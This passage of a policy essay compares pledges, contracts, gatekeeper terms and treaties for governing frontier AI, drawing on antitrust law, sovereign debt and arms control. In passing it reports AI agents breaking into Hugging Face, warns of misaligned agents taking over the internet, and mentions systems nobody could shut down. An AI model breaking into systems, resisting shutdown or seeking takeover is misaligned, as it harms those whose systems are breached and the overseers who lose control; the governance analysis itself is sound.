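The case against pledges starts from the same history. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, written for the Brookings Institution, Wheeler doubts that the industry alone can make AI companies' decisions serve the public interest. Companies have kept promises that demanded little of them more reliably than burdensome ones. The promise to stop would be the most burdensome, and most of the twelve frameworks left it undefined, while Anthropic withdrew it in its own policy.

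Reputation is supposed to make companies keep their pledges, but it may not distinguish well enough between those that do and those that don't. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in September 2026 found that three quarters of Americans thought AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. If the public distrusts all of them, a company gains little by keeping a promise that its rivals break. Sacks argued that existing laws would punish negligent companies anyway. Safety advocates replied that those laws apply only after the damage is done, which is a serious weakness if the damage could be very large.

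A pledge can also take the place of a law. Basu writes that the Joint Commitment made self-regulation Washington's official response to the safety failures, and Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the meeting let the government appear to listen without giving up its view that regulation holds back innovation. The US Treasury had similarly used Mexico's bond in 2003 as evidence that a treaty was unnecessary, but that bond contained a clause that a court would enforce. The timing of the Senate objection does not show that the pledge caused it, and the bill might have failed even without the White House ceremony.

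Whether a pledge leads to a law or replaces one probably depends on how precise it is. California could turn published frameworks into a legal duty because they were documents a court could read. The companies' more recent requests give legislators less that they could write into law. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had been asking governments to do, and found a variety of proposals without clear rules.

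## Contracts that could carry AI safety terms

Unlike a pledge, a contract gives someone the right to sue for a remedy that a court can grant. This works well for bonds. If a government fails to pay, the bondholder knows how much it is owed, and a New York court can award that sum.

Safety promises are harder to enforce, because the other party may lose little when someone breaks one. Suppose two developers agree to test every model for a month before release, and one releases early. The other may lose customers but would struggle to prove how many. The people most at risk from the untested model did not sign the contract. The developers could set a payment for breach in advance, although courts may refuse to enforce a sum far out of proportion to what the other side stood to lose. They could also agree that a court may order the release to stop.

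### Agreements to pause

*Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a scheme that could take the form of a contract between developers. As *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes it, developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and the others would stop developing similar models. Work would resume once the danger had been investigated and the models met agreed safety thresholds.

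The scheme has four versions, and a developer can avoid the first three by declining to take part.

| Version | What binds a developer | Who could enforce the pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Only public pressure | Nobody | Low, if each company decides alone |
| Agreement among developers | A contract with its rivals | The rivals | High |
| Shared auditor | A separate contract with an auditor that tests everyone's models | The auditor | Lower, but still serious |
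| Legal duty | A statute | A public authority | Very low |

Besides the antitrust problem, the agreement among developers gives them little reason to insist on hard tests, because if one company's failed test stops everyone's work, its rivals also want it to pass. An independent auditor would not share that interest, provided that the developers could not easily replace the auditor.

No group of developers is known to have signed such a contract, although several have moved towards the idea. Anthropic said in 2026 that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. OpenAI paused its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nothing obliged its rivals to stop too. Fortune (2026) reported that in July more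 than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary.

### Why a joint pause may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Under the rule of reason, courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause in developing and releasing products looks very much like an agreement to limit output.

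Safety may not be a defence even under the rule of reason. An association of engineers once banned competitive bidding among its members and argued that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient about AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and if it lost, it would pay three times the damage. If ten million subscribers had each lost $20, it would owe $600 million.

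A pause is more likely to hold if the companies commit to it in writing, check on one another and penalise any that break it, but each of these terms is also evidence of an illegal agreement.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether they needed an antitrust exemption. Dario Amodei wanted the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Sam Altman saw no need to wait for one. Altman is right about steps a company can take alone, but an agreement between companies to limit the pace of development could violate the Sherman Act.

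On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the subscriptions. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The complaint cites Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence that they went ahead anyway. It also cites OpenAI's policy chief, who confirmed that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun weeks earlier. It does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Its weak point is that the executives publicly supported a slowdown without announcing a common speed or date, which may not amount to an agreement.

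The government was hostile to an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for an exemption and new regulations at the same time, because the regulations could keep out new competitors (Godoy 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Companies still approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption. The administration called this "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao called the request "a ruse" (2026, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*).

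Many antitrust lawyers think companies can do a lot together on safety without an antitrust exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that several existing routes give them room for this work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed it but welcomed guidance, such as a letter in which the Justice Department says whether it would challenge a planned arrangement. One expert warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition.

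Guidance would help with joint testing and information sharing, but it would do much less to protect a pause. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue regardless of the Justice Department's position, so a letter would not have prevented the subscribers' lawsuit. Congress could provide firmer protection. An earlier article in Lawfare suggests copying the exemption that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Felstead's cleanest solution is a statute that requires developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. He considers it the least likely in the near term.

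### The windfall clause

A developer can sign a windfall clause alone, which largely avoids the antitrust problem. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies commit in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, for example by retraining people who lose their jobs to AI. The rates work like those of an income tax, but the brackets depend on the size of the world economy.

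| Part of the company's annual profit, as a share of gross world product | Share to give away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose a company made a profit of $5 trillion in a year when the world economy produced $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, about $24 billion on the profit between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, and $464 billion on the rest. The total of $488 billion is just under 10% of its profit.

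O'Keefe and colleagues estimated that this promise would cost about $650 million in present value if the company had a 1% chance of earning such profits by 2060. They argue that American corporate law would allow it, because courts judge a gift by its expected cost when directors approve it. They compare the promise to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, which later brought him more than $5 billion. If the company waited until its chance had risen to 10%, the promise would cost about $6.5 billion, and shareholders would have more reason to object.

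The clause might also make companies less reckless. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) presents a model in which companies have less to gain from racing if they have promised to give away part of the profit from winning. But at the rates proposed in 2019, the winner in the example would keep 90% of its profit, so the effect would probably be small.

No frontier developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. The proposal did not settle who would monitor and enforce the clause. The organisation that distributes the money would be a natural choice, since it would know what it was owed. A signatory could still try to avoid paying through loopholes or creative accounting.

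### Terms set by gatekeepers

Gatekeepers such as suppliers, insurers and customers can put safety terms in their contracts with a developer that would never sign an agreement with its rivals. If each gatekeeper sets its own terms, the antitrust risk is also lower than when competitors agree to restrain themselves.

| Contract | Whom it binds | Who could enforce it, and how | Does it exist? | How to avoid it |
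|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sale | The buyer | The supplier, by refusing further orders | Safety terms are only an idea | Buy elsewhere or rent computing power |
| Cloud access | The customer | The provider, by suspending the account | Rules against misuse exist; safety terms for training are an idea | Change provider or build a data centre |
| Insurance | The policyholder | The insurer, by raising the price or refusing a claim | Insurers are testing policies for some AI errors | Go without insurance |
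| Loan | The borrower | The lender, by demanding early repayment | Safety terms are only an idea | Raise money from shareholders |
| Share offering | The company selling shares | Investors, by suing over misleading statements | Disclosure rules exist, but they don't require safe conduct | Stay private, or disclose the danger and carry on |
| Government purchase | The supplier and the government | Either side, by suing or ending the contract | Yes, and the terms are in dispute | Give up government sales |
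| Licence for public weights | Those who accept the licence | The original developer, by suing | Yes, with limits on use | Ignore the licence or use another model |

Chip suppliers have the most leverage but little reason to use it, because they earn money from careless customers too. They also lose much of their power after delivery, whereas a cloud provider can still cut off a customer that breaks the rules. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and develop their own models, so they would be enforcing safety terms against their competitors. A rival could reasonably suspect that a safety term was meant to hold it back.

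Lenders and shareholders mainly want to protect their money. A lender might require outside testing if it feared an accident would bankrupt the borrower, but it has less reason to care about harm that the borrower would never have to pay for. Share offerings impose even weaker limits, because a company can lower its safeguards once it has plainly disclosed to investors that it may do so.

Licences for models with public weights are hard to enforce. Meta's licence for its Llama models forbids certain dangerous uses, but anyone who has downloaded the weights can run the model without Meta's help, and Meta may never learn of a breach. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, gives the example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability may be fairly clear, but the American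 developer's is unsettled.

Insurers seem better suited to the task because they lose money when their customers have accidents. Tran notes that major insurers are piloting policies for losses from chatbot errors, where the victim and the damage are relatively easy to identify. Catastrophes are much harder to insure. For nuclear accidents, for example, the state often has to cover losses above a ceiling.

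A ceiling also weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent accidents. Suppose a precaution cuts the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident from 1% to 0.5%, saving society an average of $500 million a year. An insurer that covers only the first $1 billion saves an average of $5 million, so it would not offer a discount large enough to pay for a precaution that cost $50 million. A law could require much higher cover, but private insurers might be unwilling to sell it.

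Some industry leaders want to use access to AI models in a similar way. In July 2026 Altman proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries and companies, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Those that did not comply could lose access to frontier models and markets. The developers would then control access for the rest of the world.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

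In the best-documented dispute over safety terms in an AI contract, the customer refused limits that the developer wanted. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes.

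After the negotiations failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. This restricted the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon. Anthropic could therefore lose business with defence contractors, as well as its own contract, for refusing the department's terms.

The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) also reported. The majority held that the department had sufficient grounds to consider the continued use of Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic disagreed and was considering further review. The department said in September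 that it had stopped using the company's products.

The rulings concerned the government's power to exclude a supplier. They did not decide whether a contract can validly limit military use, and a willing buyer could still accept such limits. But a supplier can insist on them only if the buyer needs its product badly enough. The Pentagon could do without Claude, and it also had the power to penalise the company. A government that wanted stricter safety could use its purchasing power to demand it, although a developer with enough private customers could refuse.

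### Private regulators with a government licence

In a regulatory market, the government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to sign a contract with one. The regulators would compete for customers, which might encourage them to find better ways to detect unsafe practices. Depending on their powers, they could fine a company, require an audit or withdraw its licence. A company could avoid hiring a regulator only by staying out of that government's market.

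*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to study how the government should pay regulators. In the model, an AI company that skips precautions develops its product faster and usually beats a careful rival. A high-quality regulator spends more on staff and tools and has a good chance of catching unsafe companies, while a low-quality one catches none. Companies know which kind they face before they decide how to behave. Strategies that earn more then spread among both companies and regulators.

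Paying regulators a bounty for each unsafe company they catch can be self-defeating. Suppose high-quality regulation costs a regulator 1 unit per company and the bounty is 2 units. If good regulators deter every company from taking risks, they catch nobody and lose 1 unit per company. They do better by spending less on quality, and the companies then go back to taking risks.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators every time unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. With a payment of 2, a high-quality regulator whose companies all behave safely now earns 1 unit per company. A low-quality regulator whose companies take risks loses its payment if the government discovers what it missed, so the government needs its own inspectors. In the model, this system balances safety against excessive regulation better than direct government regulation does. It still slows companies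 too much when the danger is low and skipping precautions saves a lot of time.

These results come from theory and simulation, and they assume that the government can force every company to hire a regulator. They are useful mainly as a warning about payment by results. In practice, companies that choose their own regulator may also look for a lenient one, so the system depends heavily on the government's willingness to withdraw licences.

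Demis Hassabis's proposed standards body has some of the same features. Axios describes it as funded by the industry and overseen by the federal government. Its pre-release reviews would be voluntary at first and could later become a condition of selling in the market. Amodei preferred a federal agency that could block releases from the start. Hassabis's plan would be easier to set up, but a developer in a hurry could skip the reviews until they became compulsory.

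### Whom a contract protects

The main objection to relying on contracts is that they bind only their parties and protect outsiders only if a party chooses to enforce them. If Anthropic had won its limits on surveillance and later stopped insisting on them, the people under surveillance would ordinarily have had no claim under the contract. The parties can agree to give an outsider, such as a charity or a public agency, the right to sue, but they can usually change the contract later.

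Supporters of contracts can reply that nearly every frontier developer depends on a few suppliers. Training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, and few companies can sell or rent them. If all of these suppliers required outside testing, a developer could hardly refuse, even if it had never signed a pledge. This is a good way to reach developers that won't join, at least until other suppliers catch up or developers can make do with older chips. It does not cover models whose weights are already public.

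The reply is less convincing about enforcement, because gatekeepers must also be willing to lose sales for the sake of safety. If one supplier refuses a careless developer, a competitor can take the order, so gatekeepers have a free rider problem too. If they agreed among themselves to refuse the same customers, they too could face antitrust claims. A law requiring every supplier to include the term would solve both problems, but only for suppliers subject to that law.

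## Binding AI treaties and the problem of who joins

A treaty could extend such a law to suppliers and developers in many countries, but only in those that join. An IMF amendment can bind a member that rejected it, but no AI treaty has such a rule. The only binding international treaty devoted to AI opened for signature in September 2024, and two years later it had one ratification.

### The Council of Europe's convention

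The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. Its Framework Convention on AI is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States that join the convention must, for example, provide a remedy for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. The convention does not require developers to test a model before release, and it does not limit how capable a model may be.

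Article 3, as published by the Council of the EU, applies the convention in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, a member must address the risks but can choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records three choices. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly, the EU will rely on its AI Act, and Ukraine promised "other appropriate measures". The convention therefore adds little to frontier developers' existing obligations in Europe, and a member elsewhere could require very little of its companies.

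The convention excludes national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes most research on systems not yet available for use, including much of the training and internal testing that worries safety researchers. SecurityWeek quotes Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, who called the text "overbroad and fraught with caveats" and questioned whether anyone could enforce it.

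The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is not yet in force, so nobody can enforce it. According to the Council of Europe, it needs five ratifications, including three from the Council's member states. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, among them the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026, and the EU does not count towards the three because it is not a member of the Council of Europe. At least three months must pass after the fifth ratification, so the convention cannot take effect before February 2027.

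### Talks between governments in late 2026

The United States and China, whose companies build most frontier models, have started talking about AI risks but have not announced any limits on development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue between the two countries and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. Before the talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged both sides to agree on which dangers were urgent and to share safety research. The Institute for Progress, another American think tank, wants the dialogue to produce joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to check compliance.

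Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements released after the meeting. These commitments are pledges at best, and each government can describe them as it likes.

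On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The Council of Europe's much less demanding convention has taken more than a year to receive one ratification. The General Assembly could adopt a text by majority vote, as it did on sovereign debt in 2015, but the vote would not bind a government that objected.

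### Three proposals for stricter agreements

Most proposed treaties use the amount of computation needed to train a model to decide whether to regulate it. Computation is measured in arithmetic operations, and models trained with more of them tend to be more capable. The operations run on specialised chips, which governments can count and control more easily than ideas. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, so the strictest would cover models trained with ten thousand times less computation than the most lenient. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify the models it classes as most risky. Any fixed threshold soon becomes too lenient, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same computation. Some researchers would revise the threshold every couple of months.

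Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. A developer that wanted to exceed the threshold would have to pass audits of its model, information security and risk management. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

The audits are the difficult part. A thorough audit exposes commercial and military secrets, so an institute may be able to examine only models built in its own country. The United States would then have to accept a Chinese institute's finding that a Chinese model was safe, and China would have to do the same for American models. The test results would also be open to dispute, so a government ordered to pause could always argue about what they meant. A model that does badly on a test of weapons knowledge is probably harmless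 in that respect, but one that does well may still be unable to help an amateur build a weapon. The British institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, expects that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if developers built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty, which would stop progress, possibly for decades, until developers could continue safely. The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, both released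 in 2025, which took roughly four and five times as much computation.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty with an executive council that would start with only the United States and China and could later admit others. Members would find existing AI chips, bring them into monitored facilities and track new ones from the factory. They would also ban research that brought superintelligence closer or made cheating harder to detect. Countries that refused to cooperate could face export controls and sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up America's lead and risk leaking secrets, and that governments do not currently have the political will to adopt it.

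In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked for slower progress instead of a halt. The last of his three steps is coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments. He outlined levels of agreement ranging from bans on particular uses of AI to a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A government may lose little by accepting a ban on uses it never wanted. A speed limit is much harder to agree on because it would slow the work that each side considers most valuable.

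*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November, describes how a speed limit on using AI to build AI could work within one country. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Amodei wants a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait and delayed part of the training of its next model by at least six weeks.

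Suppose a company needs 90 days to build each new model with the help of the last, and can do nothing useful during any required wait between models. With no wait, it completes about four models a year. A 14-day wait reduces that to 3.5, and a 60-day wait to 2.4. Anthropic's voluntary rule would therefore slow it down much less than the rule it wants the law to impose on everyone, which is understandable because its rivals have promised nothing similar.

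### Why valuable treaties attract few members

A state can usually leave a treaty, so the treaty lasts only if each member does better inside than outside. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett concluded that such a treaty can keep many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would achieve without it.

Suppose ten identical countries can each take a safety measure that costs 5 units. Treaty members take it only if their combined benefit exceeds their combined cost. The table compares a valuable measure, which gives every country 2 units of benefit each time one country takes it, with a minor measure, which gives every country 0.6.

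| | Valuable measure | Minor measure |
|---|---|---|
| Each country's gain if all ten act | 15 | 1 |
| Number of members that will stay | 3 | 9 |
| Gain for each member | 1 | 0.4 |
| Gain for each outsider | 6 | 5.4 |
| Total gain, compared with the maximum | 45 of 150 | 9 of 10 |

With three members, the valuable measure gives each of them 6 units at a cost of 5, a net gain of 1. The three stay together because if one left, the other two would receive only 4 each and would stop too, leaving the country that left with 0. A fourth country would net 3 if it joined, but it already gets 6 without contributing. The minor measure keeps nine members because it is barely worthwhile even for nine, so the agreement collapses if any of them leaves.

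Negotiators can attract more members to a treaty by asking each for less. If one country cheats, the others can punish it by suspending their own efforts, but this hurts them too. They lose less by suspending a weak agreement, so the threat is more believable. Treaties therefore tend to have fewer members the more they require of each.

The countries in Barrett's model are identical, which makes his result too pessimistic for AI in one respect. A treaty with three members would cover most frontier development if two of them were the United States and China, and those two would matter much more than a hundred other signatories.

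### Bringing in outsiders

A minimum participation clause keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have joined. If the treaty on the valuable measure required all ten, each country would have to choose between gaining 15 and gaining nothing. The clause also protects the first to sign, since a country that acted alone would lose 3. But if one country refused, the other nine could still gain 13 each by dropping the clause and going ahead. A country that expects them to do this has a reason to refuse, because it would then gain 18 without adopting the measure itself.

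A clause that requires particular countries to ratify a treaty before it takes effect gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force thirty years later. An AI treaty would have to name the United States and China, since neither is likely to accept limits without the other, but naming every state with a promising AI company would be a mistake because each would gain a veto.

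Trade measures make it more expensive to stay out. In the example, a country loses a net 3 units by joining, so a penalty of more than 3 units for staying out would persuade it to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned its members from trading the harmful chemicals with countries outside it, and every UN member eventually joined. William Nordhaus calculated in *Climate Clubs* (2015) that fairly small tariffs on all imports from outsiders could hold together a large group committed to cutting emissions.

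Scholefield and colleagues describe a similar plan for AI. An international organisation would certify countries that met safety standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the United States should be ready to threaten China's trade to get a mutual deal. The threat might work, but China can retaliate, as it did in 2025 by restricting exports of rare earths. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the military balance may also put up with any tariff.

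Side payments can bring countries into a treaty when penalties would not. In the example, the three members could pay the other seven slightly more than 3 each to join, about 21 in total. This would add 42 to what the three receive, so they would gain overall, although each would prefer the other two to pay. The Montreal Protocol's members set up a fund in 1990 to cover poorer countries' costs. Members of an AI treaty could offer computing power, security guarantees or a share of the economic benefits. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, so it has little left to threaten on chip sales, but it could offer to relax the restrictions if China accepted inspections.

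A club combines these methods by reserving some benefits for members. Amodei would begin with coordination among democratic countries, which is easier to arrange than a global treaty. *The limits of a coalition of democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, argues, however, that a body with authority over the most dangerous systems needs legitimacy beyond any one coalition. A club of democracies could set common standards and prepare inspections, but China would remain free to continue developing AI and might see the club as an attempt to contain it.

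### When one outsider is enough

How much harm an outsider causes depends on the kind of risk. Some damage from AI, such as ordinary scams or the speed at which workers lose their jobs, depends roughly on what all developers do combined. If most developers are careful, most of that damage disappears.

A developer outside the agreement can do more harm when any one company could cause an accident. Suppose each of five developers has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. If four of them agree to reduce their own risk to 1%, it falls to about 14%. That agreement is well worth having, but most of the remaining risk comes from the fifth developer. If the fifth also reduces its risk to 1%, the chance of at least one disaster falls to 5%.

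Publishing a dangerous model's weights is worse, because a single developer can undo everyone else's precautions. If anyone can download a model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon, other companies' refusals to help no longer protect anybody.

A halt to superintelligence also depends on the least careful developer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China stopped together without restraining anyone else, the next competitor would probably catch up within a couple of years. They therefore want a halt that covers every country.

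Amodei believes that an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk. Whether a treaty between two countries is enough depends largely on how long that work takes. If researchers can solve the main safety problems in two years, the treaty could succeed before an outsider catches up. If they need decades, the treaty would mostly change who builds the dangerous system.

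The last outsider also has a better reason to stop than Barrett's free riders do, because once everyone else has halted, its decision alone determines whether the danger remains. A government that feared extinction would want its own companies to stop even without a penalty, while one that doubted the danger would see a chance to take the lead as its rivals waited. Agreement about how serious the risk is may therefore matter as much as sanctions, which makes the modest scientific exchanges between the United States and China more valuable than they appear.

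### What inspectors could see

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two countries to trust each other. But each would still need to know that the other was holding back. Scher and colleagues would use many of the methods that governments already use to look for secret weapons programmes, including supply-chain records, power consumption, intelligence services, inspections and whistleblowers. Large data centres are hard to hide, and new chips are easiest to track because few factories make the most advanced ones.

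MIRI's proposed treaty would be hard to enforce against small groups of chips. Nvidia's B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. At half that speed, a hundred of them would reach the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in about 51 days. In the same time, a single chip would reach 10²², the level that requires approval. Inspectors would therefore have to account for clusters that could fit in an ordinary office building, including chips companies had bought years before the treaty.

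Inspectors who can visit a data centre still need to know what its chips are doing. If a treaty stopped training but allowed the use of existing models, inspectors would have to tell the two activities apart. This is getting harder because one common training method has a model generate huge numbers of answers and learn from the best, and models also generate answers for customers. Inspectors could examine the software and records more closely, but that would expose more secrets.

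Research is even harder to monitor. A better algorithm may fit in a short document or in someone's memory, and it could let a country reach a dangerous capability with far less computation than was expected when the treaty was written. MIRI's draft relies on interviews and whistleblowers to monitor research, which would probably work better in open societies than in closed ones.

A speed limit has a similar problem. Satellites cannot show whether a company waited 60 days before letting a model help its researchers. The embedded evaluators in Amodei's plan could find out, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. An American company might accept evaluators from an American organisation, but each government would find it much harder to let the other's evaluators work inside its leading laboratories.

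Arms control suggests limiting a first agreement to what each side can check. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they could detect violations from a distance. They left out underground tests after failing to agree on inspections. France and China refused to join and tested in the atmosphere for years afterwards. On the same principle, the United States and China could begin with the largest data centres and leave research for later, though this would omit a growing part of the danger.

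### The sceptics and the hope of a crisis

Many researchers doubt that a treaty is feasible soon. Scholefield and colleagues report that the main reasons are economic and geopolitical competition, different approaches to regulation in the United States, China and Europe, and how long it takes to negotiate and ratify a treaty. These sceptics would strengthen existing organisations and rely on non-binding standards for now. In the United States, a formal treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting, or 67 if all 100 take part. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but the next president may abandon them.

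A serious objection to binding treaties is that they take too long. Amodei warned in September 2026 that within six to twelve months a group of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over much of the internet. No treaty that needed dozens of ratifications could be ready by then, but the objection is weaker against an agreement that starts with two governments. Non-binding standards can come sooner, though they would not restrain a state determined to win the AI race.

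The sceptics have a stronger argument from the history of nuclear weapons. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan. The Americans would have given up their bombs only after inspections and controls were in place, and no country could have vetoed punishment for a violation. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have stopped its programme while the Americans still had a monopoly. Salib's warning about China describes the same difficulty. A treaty that freezes AI development preserves the leader's advantage, but the leader would have to give up that advantage under a treaty that lets the second country catch up. Under MIRI's draft, the United States would lose its lead, which makes the draft more plausible as an offer to China and less plausible in Washington.

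If no treaty is possible, governments may still try to slow one another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes a world in which countries threaten to sabotage any rival's project that gets too far ahead. This needs less cooperation than a treaty, but each side must be able to see the other's progress and reach its computers. Barnett and Scher consider the risk of war high.

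Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, argued in March 2026 that a crisis could make an agreement possible. Later events only partly support this. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Amodei cited the incident as one of two reasons he now wanted a slowdown. By December the United States and China had begun a dialogue and several governments and companies had signed pledges, but no state had accepted a binding limit on AI development. A larger accident might change more minds, but it might also lead governments to blame a foreign rival and speed up their own programmes. If the accident involved a system that nobody could shut down, a treaty would come too late.

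The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is a more encouraging example, since the partial test ban followed within ten months. But negotiators had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and the United Kingdom had presented a draft of a partial ban two months before the crisis. Scher and colleagues similarly want a text ready for when leaders decide to act. Chip records and inspection methods take longer to prepare than a text, and governments could start on them without first agreeing to stop anything.

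## Where the comparison between bonds and AI holds and where it fails

Researchers looking for precedents for AI agreements rarely choose sovereign debt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) lists arms control, civil aviation, the UN's climate science panel and financial standard-setters among the models scholars have used, but not debt restructuring. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) borrows from the trade, shipping, aviation and climate regimes.

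Tran comes closer, grouping public debt defaults with AI emergencies that need a fast, coordinated response, but does not discuss collective action clauses. *Governing Sovereign Bankruptcy* (Brooks, 2019) compares treaties, non-binding principles and contracts as ways to govern debt restructuring, but does not apply the comparison to AI. No published study appears to compare collective action clauses with AI agreements, so the seven tests below are inferences from the two histories.

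### Seven tests

| | Sovereign bonds | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reluctant party inside the agreement? | Usually. Hamilton Reserve Bank owned one of Sri Lanka's bonds. | Often not. DeepSeek did not sign the Seoul commitments. |
| Can a court enforce it? | Yes. Elliott won a judgment of more than $55 million against Peru. | Rarely. The Joint Commitment states no consequences for a company that ignores it. |
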